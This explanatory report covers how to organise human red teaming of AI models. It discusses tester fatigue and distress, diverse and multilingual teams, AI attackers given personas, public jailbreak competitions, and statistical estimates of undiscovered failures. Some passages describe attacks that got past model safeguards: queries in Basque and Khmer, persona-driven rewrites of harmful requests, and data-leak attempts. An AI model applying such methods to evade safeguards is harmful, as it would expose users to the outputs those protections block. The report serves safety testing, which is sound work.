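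Experts with little time can contribute without attending every session. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* wanted experts from different fields to write the first set of problems, which automated tools could then build on. A doctor with four hours could spend the first two describing dangerous situations for skilled attackers to test, and the last two reading the answers the attackers got.

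## Do testers find less as they tire?

Testers seem likely to find less as they tire. An expert who spends two hours reading a model's answers may judge the last ones less carefully than the first, and a tester who attacks a model all day may run out of energy or ideas. However, no published study of AI red teaming appears to report findings by hour or by their order within a session, so there is no direct evidence. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), there was also little empirical research on how the work affects testers psychologically. More has appeared since, but it mostly covers how testers feel rather than how much they find.

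### What 45 minutes of testing did to 20 people

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* has the most detailed measurements of strain. The 20 participants were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces prejudice. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice, except for one who stopped ten minutes early. They made 82 attempts, about one per person every 11 minutes, and 52 succeeded.

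Afterwards, participants rated their workload from 1 to 10. Effort averaged 8.40, mental demand 7.00 and frustration 5.75. Their distress, which they rated from 0 to 100 before and after the task, rose considerably (effect size 1.08, where 0.8 is conventionally large). They became more conscious of stigma and felt that other people valued their group less. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. They had already excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have suffered more.

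Many participants were also proud to be helping make AI safer for people like them. Some were relieved when an attack failed, because the model had defended their group. Self-esteem and positive feelings showed no clear change. Fourteen participants wanted more than 45 minutes and four thought the time was about right, so people can evidently find a session stressful and still want to continue.

None of this shows whether findings declined. Participants rated their workload only once, and the paper gives total successes without saying when they occurred. It reports that most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success, so they may have found more towards the end. Even with exact times, a decline would be hard to detect, because with only about 41 attempts in each half of the session, a fall in the success rate from 70% to 56% could easily be due to chance.

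### Learning, tiredness and distress

Testers' output can change during a session for several reasons at once. They learn how the model responds, which helps them find more. They also get tired, so they make fewer attempts, have weaker ideas or fail to notice when an attack has worked. Distress can change what they are willing to attempt or read.

The table shows how learning can hide tiredness. All the numbers are invented.

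| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings if the tester never tired | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Share of those findings a tired tester still makes | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Actual findings | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the fourth hour, the tester finds almost a third less than they could have if they weren't tired. An organiser who saw only the last row would miss this, because the tester would seem to be working as well as in the first hour.

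Distress could change which failures testers find without changing how many. A tester who can't face another conversation about self-harm might switch to false legal advice and find just as many failures. The organiser would notice only by checking which topics the failures covered.

A drop in new findings is weak evidence that testers are tiring. Testers usually find the easiest failures first, so new findings may become rarer even if the testers are fully alert.

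### How distress affects the work

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries psychological risks that content moderation does not. A moderator reads racist posts, but a tester may have to think like a racist and get a model to write one. Knowing that they are dealing with a machine may not protect testers enough. In one experiment the paper cites, people who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual woman showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text.

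Pendse and colleagues, who collected no new data, draw on earlier interviews in which red teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. These testers felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. If this pattern is common, distress could drive away the most productive testers first. Other testers have had better experiences, including Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, who felt positive about their tasks.

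Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, spoke with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform employees. The workers' jobs included labelling and moderation as well as red teaming. One worker abandoned a task because its content was too "brutal". Another wanted to skip the distressing parts but felt unable to, and a third was so stressed that they ignored a request for feedback. A fourth had become used to harmful material.

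A red team could lose findings in all of these ways. A tester who leaves finds nothing more, one who keeps working despite being tired may rush, and one who can't face the paperwork may never report a failure they have seen. A tester who has grown numb could keep going longer but overlook milder harms.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, one of whom had noticed more short, vague answers when workers had not been adequately warned about upsetting content. This is the closest thing to evidence of an effect on output, but it is one person's recollection, and boredom or low pay could also have led to such answers.

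Distress can also change who does the testing. A tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* described a team that looked for AI-generated pornography. Most of its members were men at first, but those who expressed discomfort left or moved to other work, and eventually women did all the testing. Differences between the team's early and late results could therefore partly reflect the change in members.

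### Measured performance in other work

Psychologists have studied declining attention since at least 1948, when Mackworth asked people to watch a clock and respond whenever its hand jumped. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) summarises this research, in which performance on a wide range of tasks falls substantially within a typical session of 30 to 60 minutes. Many of these tasks are boring and undemanding, but testers keep inventing things to try. The results probably apply better to reviewers, such as the medical students who each read about 500 of ChatGPT's answers.

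A three-hour study of more active work found signs of both tiredness and learning. In *Understanding Cognitive Depletion in Novice NMR Analysts* (2017), beginners analysed data from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules. Forgetting, inattention and rushing generally became more common over time. But participants also used fewer inefficient strategies and abandoned fewer tasks, perhaps because they were learning. The fall in abandoned tasks could be due to chance.

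Computer security is closer to AI red teaming, but its researchers have rarely measured output over time. *Battle Ground* (2023) tracked typing accuracy during a one-hour hacking game. Most players became more accurate after the first ten minutes and less accurate in the last ten. The study had only a few players and could not establish whether stress or fatigue was responsible. Typing errors are also a poor measure of missed findings.

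In *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, Dykstra and Paul collected 361 surveys from 126 operators at the US National Security Agency. Fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12% during operations, which lasted just over five hours on average. More frustrated operators rated their own performance lower, but mental demand and effort had no clear relationship with those ratings.

Paul and Dykstra say in *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, a presentation of the same research, that fatigue and frustration begin to compound after five hours, but that operators "always pull through with performance". However, the operators were rating themselves, and Dykstra and Paul suspect that the ratings reflect a workplace where failure is not an option. Without an independent measure of what operators achieved, the surveys can't show that tiredness did no harm.

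Two larger projects recorded much of the data needed to answer this question. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had 132 professional red teamers attack simulated networks over two days to see whether decoy computers would mislead them. The researchers logged keystrokes, working time and breaks, and most participants kept a sleep diary and wore heart-rate monitors. But the paper does not report fatigue or output over time. Comparing the two days would not show the effect of tiredness either, because every group attacked a different version of the network on the second day, and the researchers had also added or removed decoys or changed what they told participants about deception.

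The second project, GAMBiT, tested whether defenders could exploit attackers' psychological biases, for instance with tempting but useless files. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, report that attackers made less progress through networks containing such traps. The study compared groups rather than early and late hours.

The project's data, which are available to other researchers, could reveal more. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes how about 60 skilled attackers each worked for two eight-hour days and answered questions every hour. In the later experiments, the questions covered mood and motivation. Researchers could compare the answers with time-stamped records of each attacker's commands. They would have to allow for difficulty, because attackers who progress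 more slowly in the afternoon may have reached better-protected computers rather than tired.

### An experiment that could separate learning from tiredness

A suitable experiment would use several tasks of similar difficulty, such as getting a model to break four different rules. Each tester would attempt all of them in a random order, so that the hardest did not always come last. The organisers would keep the models, filters and instructions the same throughout.

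OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used some of these methods to test whether models resist attacks better when they have more time to reason. Forty testers attacked a model at five reasoning-time settings in random order, without knowing which setting they faced. The study shows that these controls are practical with human testers, though it was not about fatigue.

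Random task order alone would not separate the effect of tiredness from that of practice, because testers are both more practised and more tired by the last task. The organisers could also give a random half of the testers a long break before that task, so that both groups have had the same practice but only one is rested. In the invented example above, rested testers would make about 3.2 findings in the fourth hour and the others about 2.2. Tiredness would therefore reduce findings by about one, and learning would raise them from 2.0 in the first hour to about 3.2 after a break.

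Testers might think of new attacks during the break, which would make tiredness seem to matter more than it does. To check for this, the organisers could ask a third group to do three hours of demanding but unrelated work before attacking a model for the first time. If this group found less than rested beginners did, practice and new ideas could not explain the difference.

The effect of distress should be tested separately from that of fatigue. Some testers could spend the early hours on disturbing subjects and others on neutral ones, and then everyone could attempt the same neutral task. Letting testers choose their own subjects in a final period would show whether the first group avoided disturbing ones.

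The organisers should record every attempt with its time and topic, including those that testers decline or abandon. Reviewers also get tired, so they should read the attempts in random order without knowing when each one took place. Testers must be able to stop early without losing pay, but the organisers should report how many stop. If the most exhausted people leave and the analysis ignores them, long sessions will look harmless.

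Such an experiment would need about 46 people in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.2 and 2.2 findings, assuming that findings occur at random and all testers are equally skilled. Real testers vary in skill, which would increase this number, although comparing each person with their own first hour would offset some of the increase.

### Breaks, rotation and support

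Breaks are the easiest measure to justify, but there is little evidence on how long or frequent they should be. In the study of novice analysts, confusion and slow decisions were more common just before people chose to rest. This suggests that people notice when they need a break, but it doesn't show that they worked better afterwards. In the South Korean study, participants had at least five minutes to rest after the task and could follow a breathing meditation. The researchers took the final distress ratings before this break, so the results don't show whether it helped.

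Rotation could mean replacing the tester or changing the tester's subject. A new tester is fresh, but it is usually better to finish an attack before switching testers so that no progress is lost. Testers who change subject keep what they have learned about the model and get away from disturbing material. Pendse and colleagues recommend a mix of projects because research on social workers links repetitive cases to emotional exhaustion. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of rotation as a way to keep red teamers productive.

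They also suggest borrowing from actors, who use exercises to step out of a role and then discuss how it felt to play it. Testers could use separate accounts for attacks and ordinary work, and talk to colleagues about the experience as well as the results. The practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* noticed that writing about an attacker in the third person gave them more psychological distance than writing in the first person. The researchers think this might reduce strain, but they have not tested it.

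The South Korean participants, however, often used their own painful memories to design attacks, and treated a familiar feeling of unease as a sign to press further. A technique that distanced them from this feeling might also have made them less effective. An experiment on support should therefore measure what testers find as well as their distress.

Warnings and the freedom to skip a subject protect testers more directly. Some task designers told Qian and colleagues they worried that detailed warnings would put people off, while workers wanted the warnings so they could decide what they could handle. Several workers also wanted partial pay if they had to stop. Letting people skip a subject may leave some harms with few testers, but forcing them to continue could produce half-hearted attempts that look like evidence of safety. If a tester skips a subject, the organiser should record it as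 untested and offer it to someone who is willing and rested.

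## What do more, and more varied, testers add?

A rested replacement brings fresh attention, and may also notice failures that the first tester would never have found. Suppose that every tester has the same chance *p* of finding a particular failure, and that *n* testers work independently. The chance that at least one of them finds it follows the same formula as for repeated tries:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

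If each tester's chance of finding a failure, *p*, is 0.4, two testers have a 64% chance of finding it between them, and five have a 92% chance. Each extra tester adds less than the one before, but the team's chance keeps approaching 100% as long as *p* is above zero. If nobody on the team can see the failure, *p* is zero, and so is the team's chance of finding it, however large the team.

### When more of the same testers stop helping

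Suppose a model has ten failures. Each tester from background A has a 0.4 chance of finding each of the first five but can't find the rest. Each tester from background B has the same chance of finding each of the other five but can't find the first five.

| Team | Average number of failures found | Most it could ever find |
|---|---|---|
| Five from A | 4.6 | 5 |
| Six from A | 4.8 | 5 |
| Twenty from A | 5.0 | 5 |
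| Four from A, one from B | 6.4 | 10 |
| Three from A, two from B | 7.1 | 10 |
| Ten from A, ten from B | 9.9 | 10 |

Replacing one of the five A testers with a B tester loses about 0.3 findings from the first group of failures and gains 2 from the second. The swap would be worthwhile even with a much less able B tester, as long as they had more than about a 5% chance of finding each of the five hidden failures.

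Using an average *p* for every failure makes the formula overestimate how many the testers will find. Each A tester finds two of the ten failures on average, so an organiser might set *p* at 0.2 for all ten. The formula would then predict 6.7 findings from five A testers and 9.9 from twenty, but the real averages are 4.6 and 5.0.

Real testers' backgrounds are rarely this distinct, so a varied team would probably gain less than the table shows. The gain depends on how much testers' findings differ in practice, and why.

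### How little two people's findings overlap

The best measurements of what extra testers add come from usability research. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John asked four evaluators to analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Together, the evaluators detected 93 problems. All four found 20% of these, but 46% appeared in only one evaluator's analysis.

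No single value of *p* in the discovery formula can reproduce this pattern. If *p* were two thirds, all four evaluators would find 20% of the detected problems, but only 10% would be found by just one evaluator. Some problems must have been much easier to notice than others, or the evaluators must have differed in what they noticed.

In 2001, two of these researchers reviewed 11 studies of three common evaluation methods. The average overlap between the problems two evaluators found ranged from 5% to 65%. Both beginners and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

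Sauro later collected 33 such figures in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, with a median of 27%. Evaluators agreed more when they watched the same test sessions. Sauro gives a median of 59% for these studies, although the ten figures marked in his table have a median of about 50%. The other 23 have a median of 17%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in methods and tasks, but a good deal remains when evaluators watch the same sessions. Reviewers who read the same red-teaming transcripts may differ in a similar way.

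Testers with the same abilities can still have low overlap. If two testers each have a chance *p* of finding any given failure, their expected overlap is roughly *p*/(2 − *p*). Two A testers in the example would overlap by about 25%, close to Sauro's median, even though they are interchangeable. An A tester and a B tester would not overlap at all. Low overlap is therefore a good reason to add testers, but it doesn't show that they should come from different backgrounds.

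Overlap also depends on who decides that two reports describe the same problem. Sauro found only one study that defined how it made this decision. A strict reviewer who treats slightly different descriptions as separate problems will find less overlap between any two testers.

### Testing in Spanish and Basque

A tester's *p* can be zero because of language, since someone who doesn't know Basque can't easily test a model in it. *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models* (Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with ten testers from two Spanish universities: five professors, three doctoral students, a statistician and a technician. They held two three-hour sessions in February 2025, the first mainly on bias and the second mainly on safety.

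All ten testers worked in Spanish. Three from Mondragon University, in the Basque Country, also tested in Basque, but only on Salamandra, a small model from a Spanish government programme. The team held 670 conversations and found failures in 254. A second member reviewed each apparent failure and disagreed with the original tester about only two.

| Tests of Salamandra | Basque | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
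| Bias | 24 failures in 44 conversations (55%) | 34 in 87 (39%) |
| Safety | 30 in 36 (83%) | 39 in 72 (54%) |
| Other | None held | 5 in 22 (23%) |
| *All conversations* | 54 in 80 (67.5%) | 78 in 181 (43.1%) |

The gap is too large to be easily explained by chance, and it appears for both bias and safety. But different people did much of the Spanish testing, and nobody translated the same questions into both languages, so the three Basque speakers may have been better testers or chosen more revealing questions. The results are good evidence that Salamandra failed often in Basque, but weaker evidence that the language caused the higher rate.

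Local knowledge also mattered in the Spanish tests. During 15-minute periods of free exploration, the testers mainly found political problems. Salamandra appeared to favour Ciudadanos, a defunct Spanish party, and treated corruption cases differently depending on which of two larger parties they involved. A fluent Spanish speaker from Mexico might not have noticed either problem.

### Nine countries in Singapore

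IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a much broader exercise. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, met in Singapore to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. They first agreed on which kinds of stereotype mattered most in their own countries. They worked in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December, when Tamil was also available.

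Reviewers accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that the experts flagged in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 that the online participants flagged. The organisers wanted to study everyday use, so they told testers to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. About 86% of the accepted in-person findings took only one message.

Testers found several problems only because they knew the local culture. One model wrote about three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. These choices match stereotypes in Singapore, but a reader who didn't recognise the names would have missed them. In another case, a model accepted a false and insulting meaning for a Thai idiom about older women.

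Local experts also knew what to look for. Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that prejudice in their country is often directed at young people. The organisers had started with a list of biases based on US English, which had a category for age but none for caste.

IMDA had no comparison group of outsiders, so nobody knows how many of the 1,335 findings required a local tester. Many involved familiar stereotypes, such as women doing the housework.

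Reviewers accepted 67.2% of the replies flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those flagged in English. IMDA reads this as a sign of weaker safeguards in regional languages, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language also affected the results. A difference in reviewers could also explain the gap, since people proficient in each country's language judged the regional replies and staff linked to IMDA judged the English ones. Staff in Singapore may have missed a stereotype about a Korean province that a Korean reviewer would have recognized. As at DEF CON in 2023, these percentages are not attack success rates.

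Local reviewers can also accept doubtful findings. When a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner, a tester flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity. IMDA considers the suggestion reasonable, because many people look for a partner who shares their culture. More varied testers will therefore bring more findings, but also more disagreement about what counts as one.

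In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks. A simple question in Khmer succeeded immediately. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

### Can a written persona replace a person?

Recruiting people from nine countries is expensive, so some researchers have tried describing different people to an AI attacker. *PersonaTeaming* added short biographies to an existing automated method that rewrites harmful requests. The researchers tested it on six models from 2024 and 2025, starting from up to 150 requests. They scored the diversity of the attacks from 0 to 1, with higher scores when attacks shared fewer words.

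| Persona given to the AI attacker | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| New expert attackers, generated automatically | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| New ordinary users, generated automatically | 16.0% | 0.670 |

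Using one expert persona throughout raised the success rate but made the attacks more repetitive. Generating new expert personas raised success by 46% and diversity by 7% relative to the original method. Personas of ordinary users mostly increased diversity and had little effect on success.

These gains came from an AI attacker. The paper's study of human testers does not provide a comparable measurement, because its three tasks came in a fixed order and differed in length. Its 11 practitioners spent about 10 minutes attacking by hand, 10 with a list of harms and techniques, and 30 with personas. They said the personas suggested attacks they would not have thought of, but they also had three times as long to use them.

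Writing more personas did not seem to help. Participants who wrote more of them tended to have fewer successes (correlation −0.68), while those who put more effort into editing the resulting attacks tended to have more (0.79). Both figures are uncertain because there were so few participants. The paper is also inconsistent about one participant, who has no successes in the analysis but jailbreaks a model in another passage. More editing also means more attempts, so persistence could explain why those who edited more had more successes.

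The diversity score is also limited, because two attacks can use different words but expose the same failure. A varied team is valuable because it finds different failures, which the researchers did not count.

*PersonaTeaming* concludes that personas don't replace people. The generated personas were sometimes stereotypical, and one practitioner noticed that most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group. An AI attacker can give its persona a Thai name but may have no more knowledge of Thai idioms than the model it is attacking. This makes personas a poor way to find failures caused by gaps in the target model's knowledge, though they can still give human testers new ideas.

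### What thousands of testers add

Gray Swan runs the largest public competitions. In spring 2025, its month-long challenge collected 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, as Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. According to Gray Swan (2025), about 62,000 attempts succeeded, covering 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and participants shared $171,800 in prizes.

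By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 challenges, 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. The latest challenge ran from 16 to 27 November and included 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The tracker also counts 4,508 testers, of whom 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once, although it is unclear which period this covers. Those 1,179 made 157,308 successful attacks, an average of 133 each. Many of these attacks must exploit the same weaknesses.

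Removing duplicates only partly solves this problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counts 8,648 successful attacks in the competition that CAISI analysed. The organisers had removed repeats of the same text against the same model and behaviour, but an attack with one changed word would still have counted as new.

Gray Swan's totals therefore show that large crowds produce many successful attacks, but they don't show how much the last hundred testers added. The organisers could estimate this from their existing records by drawing random groups of 50, 100 and 200 participants and counting how many combinations of model and harmful behaviour each group had broken. If the count hardly rose after 100 people, another hundred similar testers would probably add little, though people with different backgrounds might still find something new.

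### Newcomers in bug bounties

Bug bounties offer a longer record of what happens as more people join. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many findings. The discovery formula instead predicts that each new person adds less.

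Individual researchers, however, seemed to run out of bugs they could find in a single programme. Maillart and colleagues fitted curves in which a researcher's tenth bug was only about 1% as common as a first within one programme, but about 9% as common across all programmes. Researchers apparently kept finding bugs by moving to new software. The rate of findings within programmes also fell, reaching about 40% of its first-week level by the tenth week, although the rate in Twitter's programme stayed fairly steady.

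Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher finds a limited number of bugs because each has a particular combination of skills and ways of thinking. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Maillart and colleagues used records of paid rewards, which probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs will almost inevitably rise with the number of people. Some programmes may also have attracted more researchers because they covered more software, which would contain more bugs anyway.

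Researchers may also have left for new programmes, where bugs are easier to find, before they ran out of ideas. In the simplest analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Without records of working time, nobody can tell whether a regular researcher found nothing after 50 hours or stopped looking. A red team that pays by the hour and logs each tester's work could distinguish these cases.

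### Variety of background, skill and method

Organisers often recommend "diverse" teams without specifying how the members should differ. They could differ in background (such as nationality, language or membership of a targeted group), in skills (such as medicine and jailbreaking) or in the methods they use.

The evidence that testers' backgrounds matter is strongest for language. Failures in Basque and Khmer show that a red team working only in English would miss real problems. But a bilingual tester from anywhere could find some of them, so these failures are mainly evidence for testing in more languages. The prisoners' names and the Thai idiom suggest that local knowledge also matters, but no study has given insiders and outsiders the same task and compared their distinct findings.

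The evidence that testers find more because of their identity is weaker. In DeepMind's STAR exercise, belonging to the targeted group changed how people judged replies but did not significantly affect how successful their attacks were. The South Korean participants who attacked stereotypes about their own universities drew on personal memories, but no outsiders tried the same task. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, treats how to adapt red teaming to other languages and cultures as an open question and suggests drawing on people from many backgrounds.

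The benefit of varied skills has better experimental support, but that support comes from outside AI. In Nielsen's telephone banking study, usability specialists who also knew telephone systems noticed problems that other usability specialists usually missed. The medical exercises with mixed teams are weaker evidence for the same point.

Using different methods can add findings even when the testers are similar. In Itkonen and Mäntylä's later software experiment, scripted and exploratory testing each revealed a few defects that the other missed, though some of the gain from using both may have come from the extra testing time.

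Using several methods can still leave large gaps, and different tools may not find different failures. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services on ten applications with 46 known attack scenarios. Together, the services achieved 18 of the attacks, and none achieved the other 28.

### Working alone or in teams

Testers who work independently, as the discovery formula assumes, waste effort by finding the same failures. In the first example, the five A testers would make ten discoveries on average, but only 4.6 would be distinct. If they shared each discovery immediately, they could stop looking for that failure and spend the time on something else.

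Sharing can also pass on knowledge. Suppose the B tester in the mixed team teaches the four A testers to notice the hidden failures half as well as the B tester does, so their *p* rises from zero to 0.2. The team's average would increase from 6.4 to 8.1 if learning took no time from the search. But teamwork could make people think alike. If five A testers all pursued the same ideas, they might find no more than one of them would find alone, which is two on average.

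Studies of AI red teaming have not established which effect is larger. Participants in medical workshops worked in groups and most competitors on public platforms apparently worked alone, but these exercises also differed in almost every other way.

Usability research shows that teams of evaluators, like individual evaluators, find different problems. In a 1998 study that Sauro describes, four teams evaluated the same calendar program and found 162 problems, but only one problem appeared on all four lists. The average overlap between two teams was about 4%. The teams could choose their own tasks and methods, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The study gives a developer a reason to hire a second team, but it provides little evidence on whether a team finds more problems than the same people would find separately.

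A sensible compromise is to let people work alone first and share their findings afterwards. Romero-Arjona and colleagues coordinated testers without making them work together, by giving each person the same broad field but a different order of topics. If one tester ran out of time, another would probably have covered the missing topics. The organisers of a longer exercise could add a meeting halfway through, where testers explain what they found and which subjects they don't understand. Before the meeting, they should record who found each failure, because later findings will no longer be independent. Estimates of undiscovered failures often depend on how much the findings of independent testers overlap.

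## Can the failures nobody found be estimated?

If two teams test a model independently, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many failures both missed. Teams that keep finding the same failures may have few left to find, while teams whose findings rarely overlap have probably missed many. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations, and software engineers have used it since the 1970s to estimate the number of defects in a program.

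### From an overlap to a total

Biologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch a group of animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group. If a tenth of the second group is marked, the first group was probably about a tenth of the population.

Suppose that team A finds 30 failures in a model, team B finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. The calculation has four steps:

1. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 failures, or 40%.
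2. If team B was just as good at finding the failures that team A missed, it found about 40% of all the failures.
3. Team B's 24 findings are then 40% of the total, so the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60.
4. The teams know of 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so about 18 remain.

In one line, the estimated total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

The estimated coverage is 42 out of 60, or 70%. This figure is rough even if the reasoning holds. With 60 failures, chance could easily produce an overlap of 9 or 15 instead of 12, which would change the estimated total to 80 or 48. A reviewer could change it by the same amount when deciding whether three pairs of similar reports describe the same failure.

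### Why similar teams make the estimate too low

The formula works if every failure is equally easy to find and the teams don't influence each other. The table shows average results for four invented cases.

| The model's real failures | Real total | Each team finds | Both teams find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 equally easy ones | 60 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| 40 easy and 60 hard | 100 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
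| 40 easy, 60 hard and 40 that neither team could ever see | 140 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| 30 that suit team A and 30 that suit team B | 60 | 30 | 9.6 | 94 |

If some failures are harder to find than others, each team in the example might find 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Team B then finds half of team A's failures, because most of those are easy, but only 30% of all failures. From this overlap, the teams would estimate that 15 failures remained, when there were actually 55.

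Failures that neither team could find, such as those in a language nobody on either team speaks, add nothing to either list or to the overlap. So the teams would have the same records whether the model had 60, 100 or 140 failures.

The estimate can also be too high. If each team specialises, finding 80% of the failures that suit it and 20% of the others, the small overlap makes the total look larger than it is. Giving testers different topics to avoid duplicate work would cause this error. Sharing discoveries during the test could make the estimate too low or too high, because team B might repeat team A's attacks or deliberately avoid them.

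### Checks against a known number of defects

Researchers can test the method on documents whose defects they already know. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Software professionals inspected eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people inspected each version, working alone. The researchers combined these people into every possible group of two to six and compared the estimate from each group's findings with the actual number of defects.

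| Number of inspectors | Median error in the estimated number of defects |
|---|---|
| Two | 36% to 52% too low |
| Three | 28% to 34% too low |
| Four or more, with the best methods | 5% to 16%, usually too low |

The figures for two and three inspectors come from the three steadiest methods. With two inspectors and 20 real defects, these methods would typically give an estimate between 10 and 13. Other methods had smaller median errors but occasionally produced large overestimates, one of them 15 times the real number. The best methods for larger groups allowed for some defects being harder to find than others.

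Briand and colleagues tried to correct small groups' estimates by scaling them up according to the average error on other documents. This removed most of the average error, but the estimates for some documents remained far too low, and others that had been about right became too high. A red team therefore can't reliably correct its estimate by doubling it.

Inspectors' own estimates may be a useful check. The paper cites a study in which people estimated what share of the defects they had found, and their median error was zero. Individual errors could still have been large in both directions, but an organiser could easily ask testers the same question.

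Red teams would probably get worse results than the NASA inspectors. The inspectors were experienced professionals with fairly similar abilities, and everyone read the same short document. Testers of a language model differ more in skill, and no two of them have the same conversations. But red teams often have more than four members, so they could treat each person's findings as a separate sample instead of comparing only two teams.

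### The chance that the next report is new

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will describe a failure nobody has reported before. The organiser counts the failures that appear in exactly one report and divides by the number of reports. If 30 of 200 reports each describe a failure that no other report describes, the estimated chance is 30 / 200 = 15%.

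This works because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 15% chance of describing a failure that none of the other 199 describe. The next report should have about the same chance of describing a new failure, provided that testers keep working in the same way.

The 15% applies to reports, not attempts. If testers made 2,000 attempts to produce those 200 reports, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new failure is 1.5%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of undiscovered failures, because a 15% chance could come from a few fairly rare failures or from thousands of extremely rare ones.

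Two hundred reports is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula that limits the estimate's error when reports are independent random samples. With 200 reports and 95% confidence, the limit is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 51%. Lowering the limit to five points would take over 10,000 reports. These limits are worst cases, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

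### How grouping changes the answer

Good-Turing depends heavily on which reports count as the same finding. Reviewers could group the same 200 reports in several ways, as in this invented example:

| Reports count as the same finding if they share | Findings seen only once | Chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of the attack | 160 | 80% |
| The weakness and the type of harm | 30 | 15% |
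| The type of harm | 2 | 1% |

None of these groupings is wrong. Under the broadest, testers appear to have seen almost every type of harm, but a developer who wants to know which faults to repair needs more detail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it. Organisers should choose their grouping rule before testing starts, because a reviewer under pressure to release a model could lower the estimate by merging reports.

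The organiser must also keep the duplicates. If a competition accepts only the first report of each failure, every finding appears once and the estimate is always 100%. Copying makes the estimate too low. If one tester adds 100 reports from a template already on the list, the estimate falls from 15% to 10% (30 out of 300), although nobody has learned anything about the remaining failures.

One report can also contain several linked failures. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe this problem in software, where a single test may reach a thousand pieces of code for the first time. In their example, the ordinary calculation gives an impossible probability of more than 10. They instead count the tests that contain at least one discovery seen in no other test, which lowers the estimate to 3%. On eight real programs, this change cut the typical error to about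 a fifth of its previous size. A red team could do the same by counting a report once even if it lists ten failures that nobody else has reported.

### Estimates in automated software testing

Most of the recent evidence on these methods comes from fuzzers, which are programs that test other software by generating huge numbers of inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared a fuzzer to an ecologist surveying a forest. Each input is like an animal, and the path it takes through the code is like its species. Ecologists had spent decades estimating how many species they had not yet seen, and Böhme applied their methods to software.

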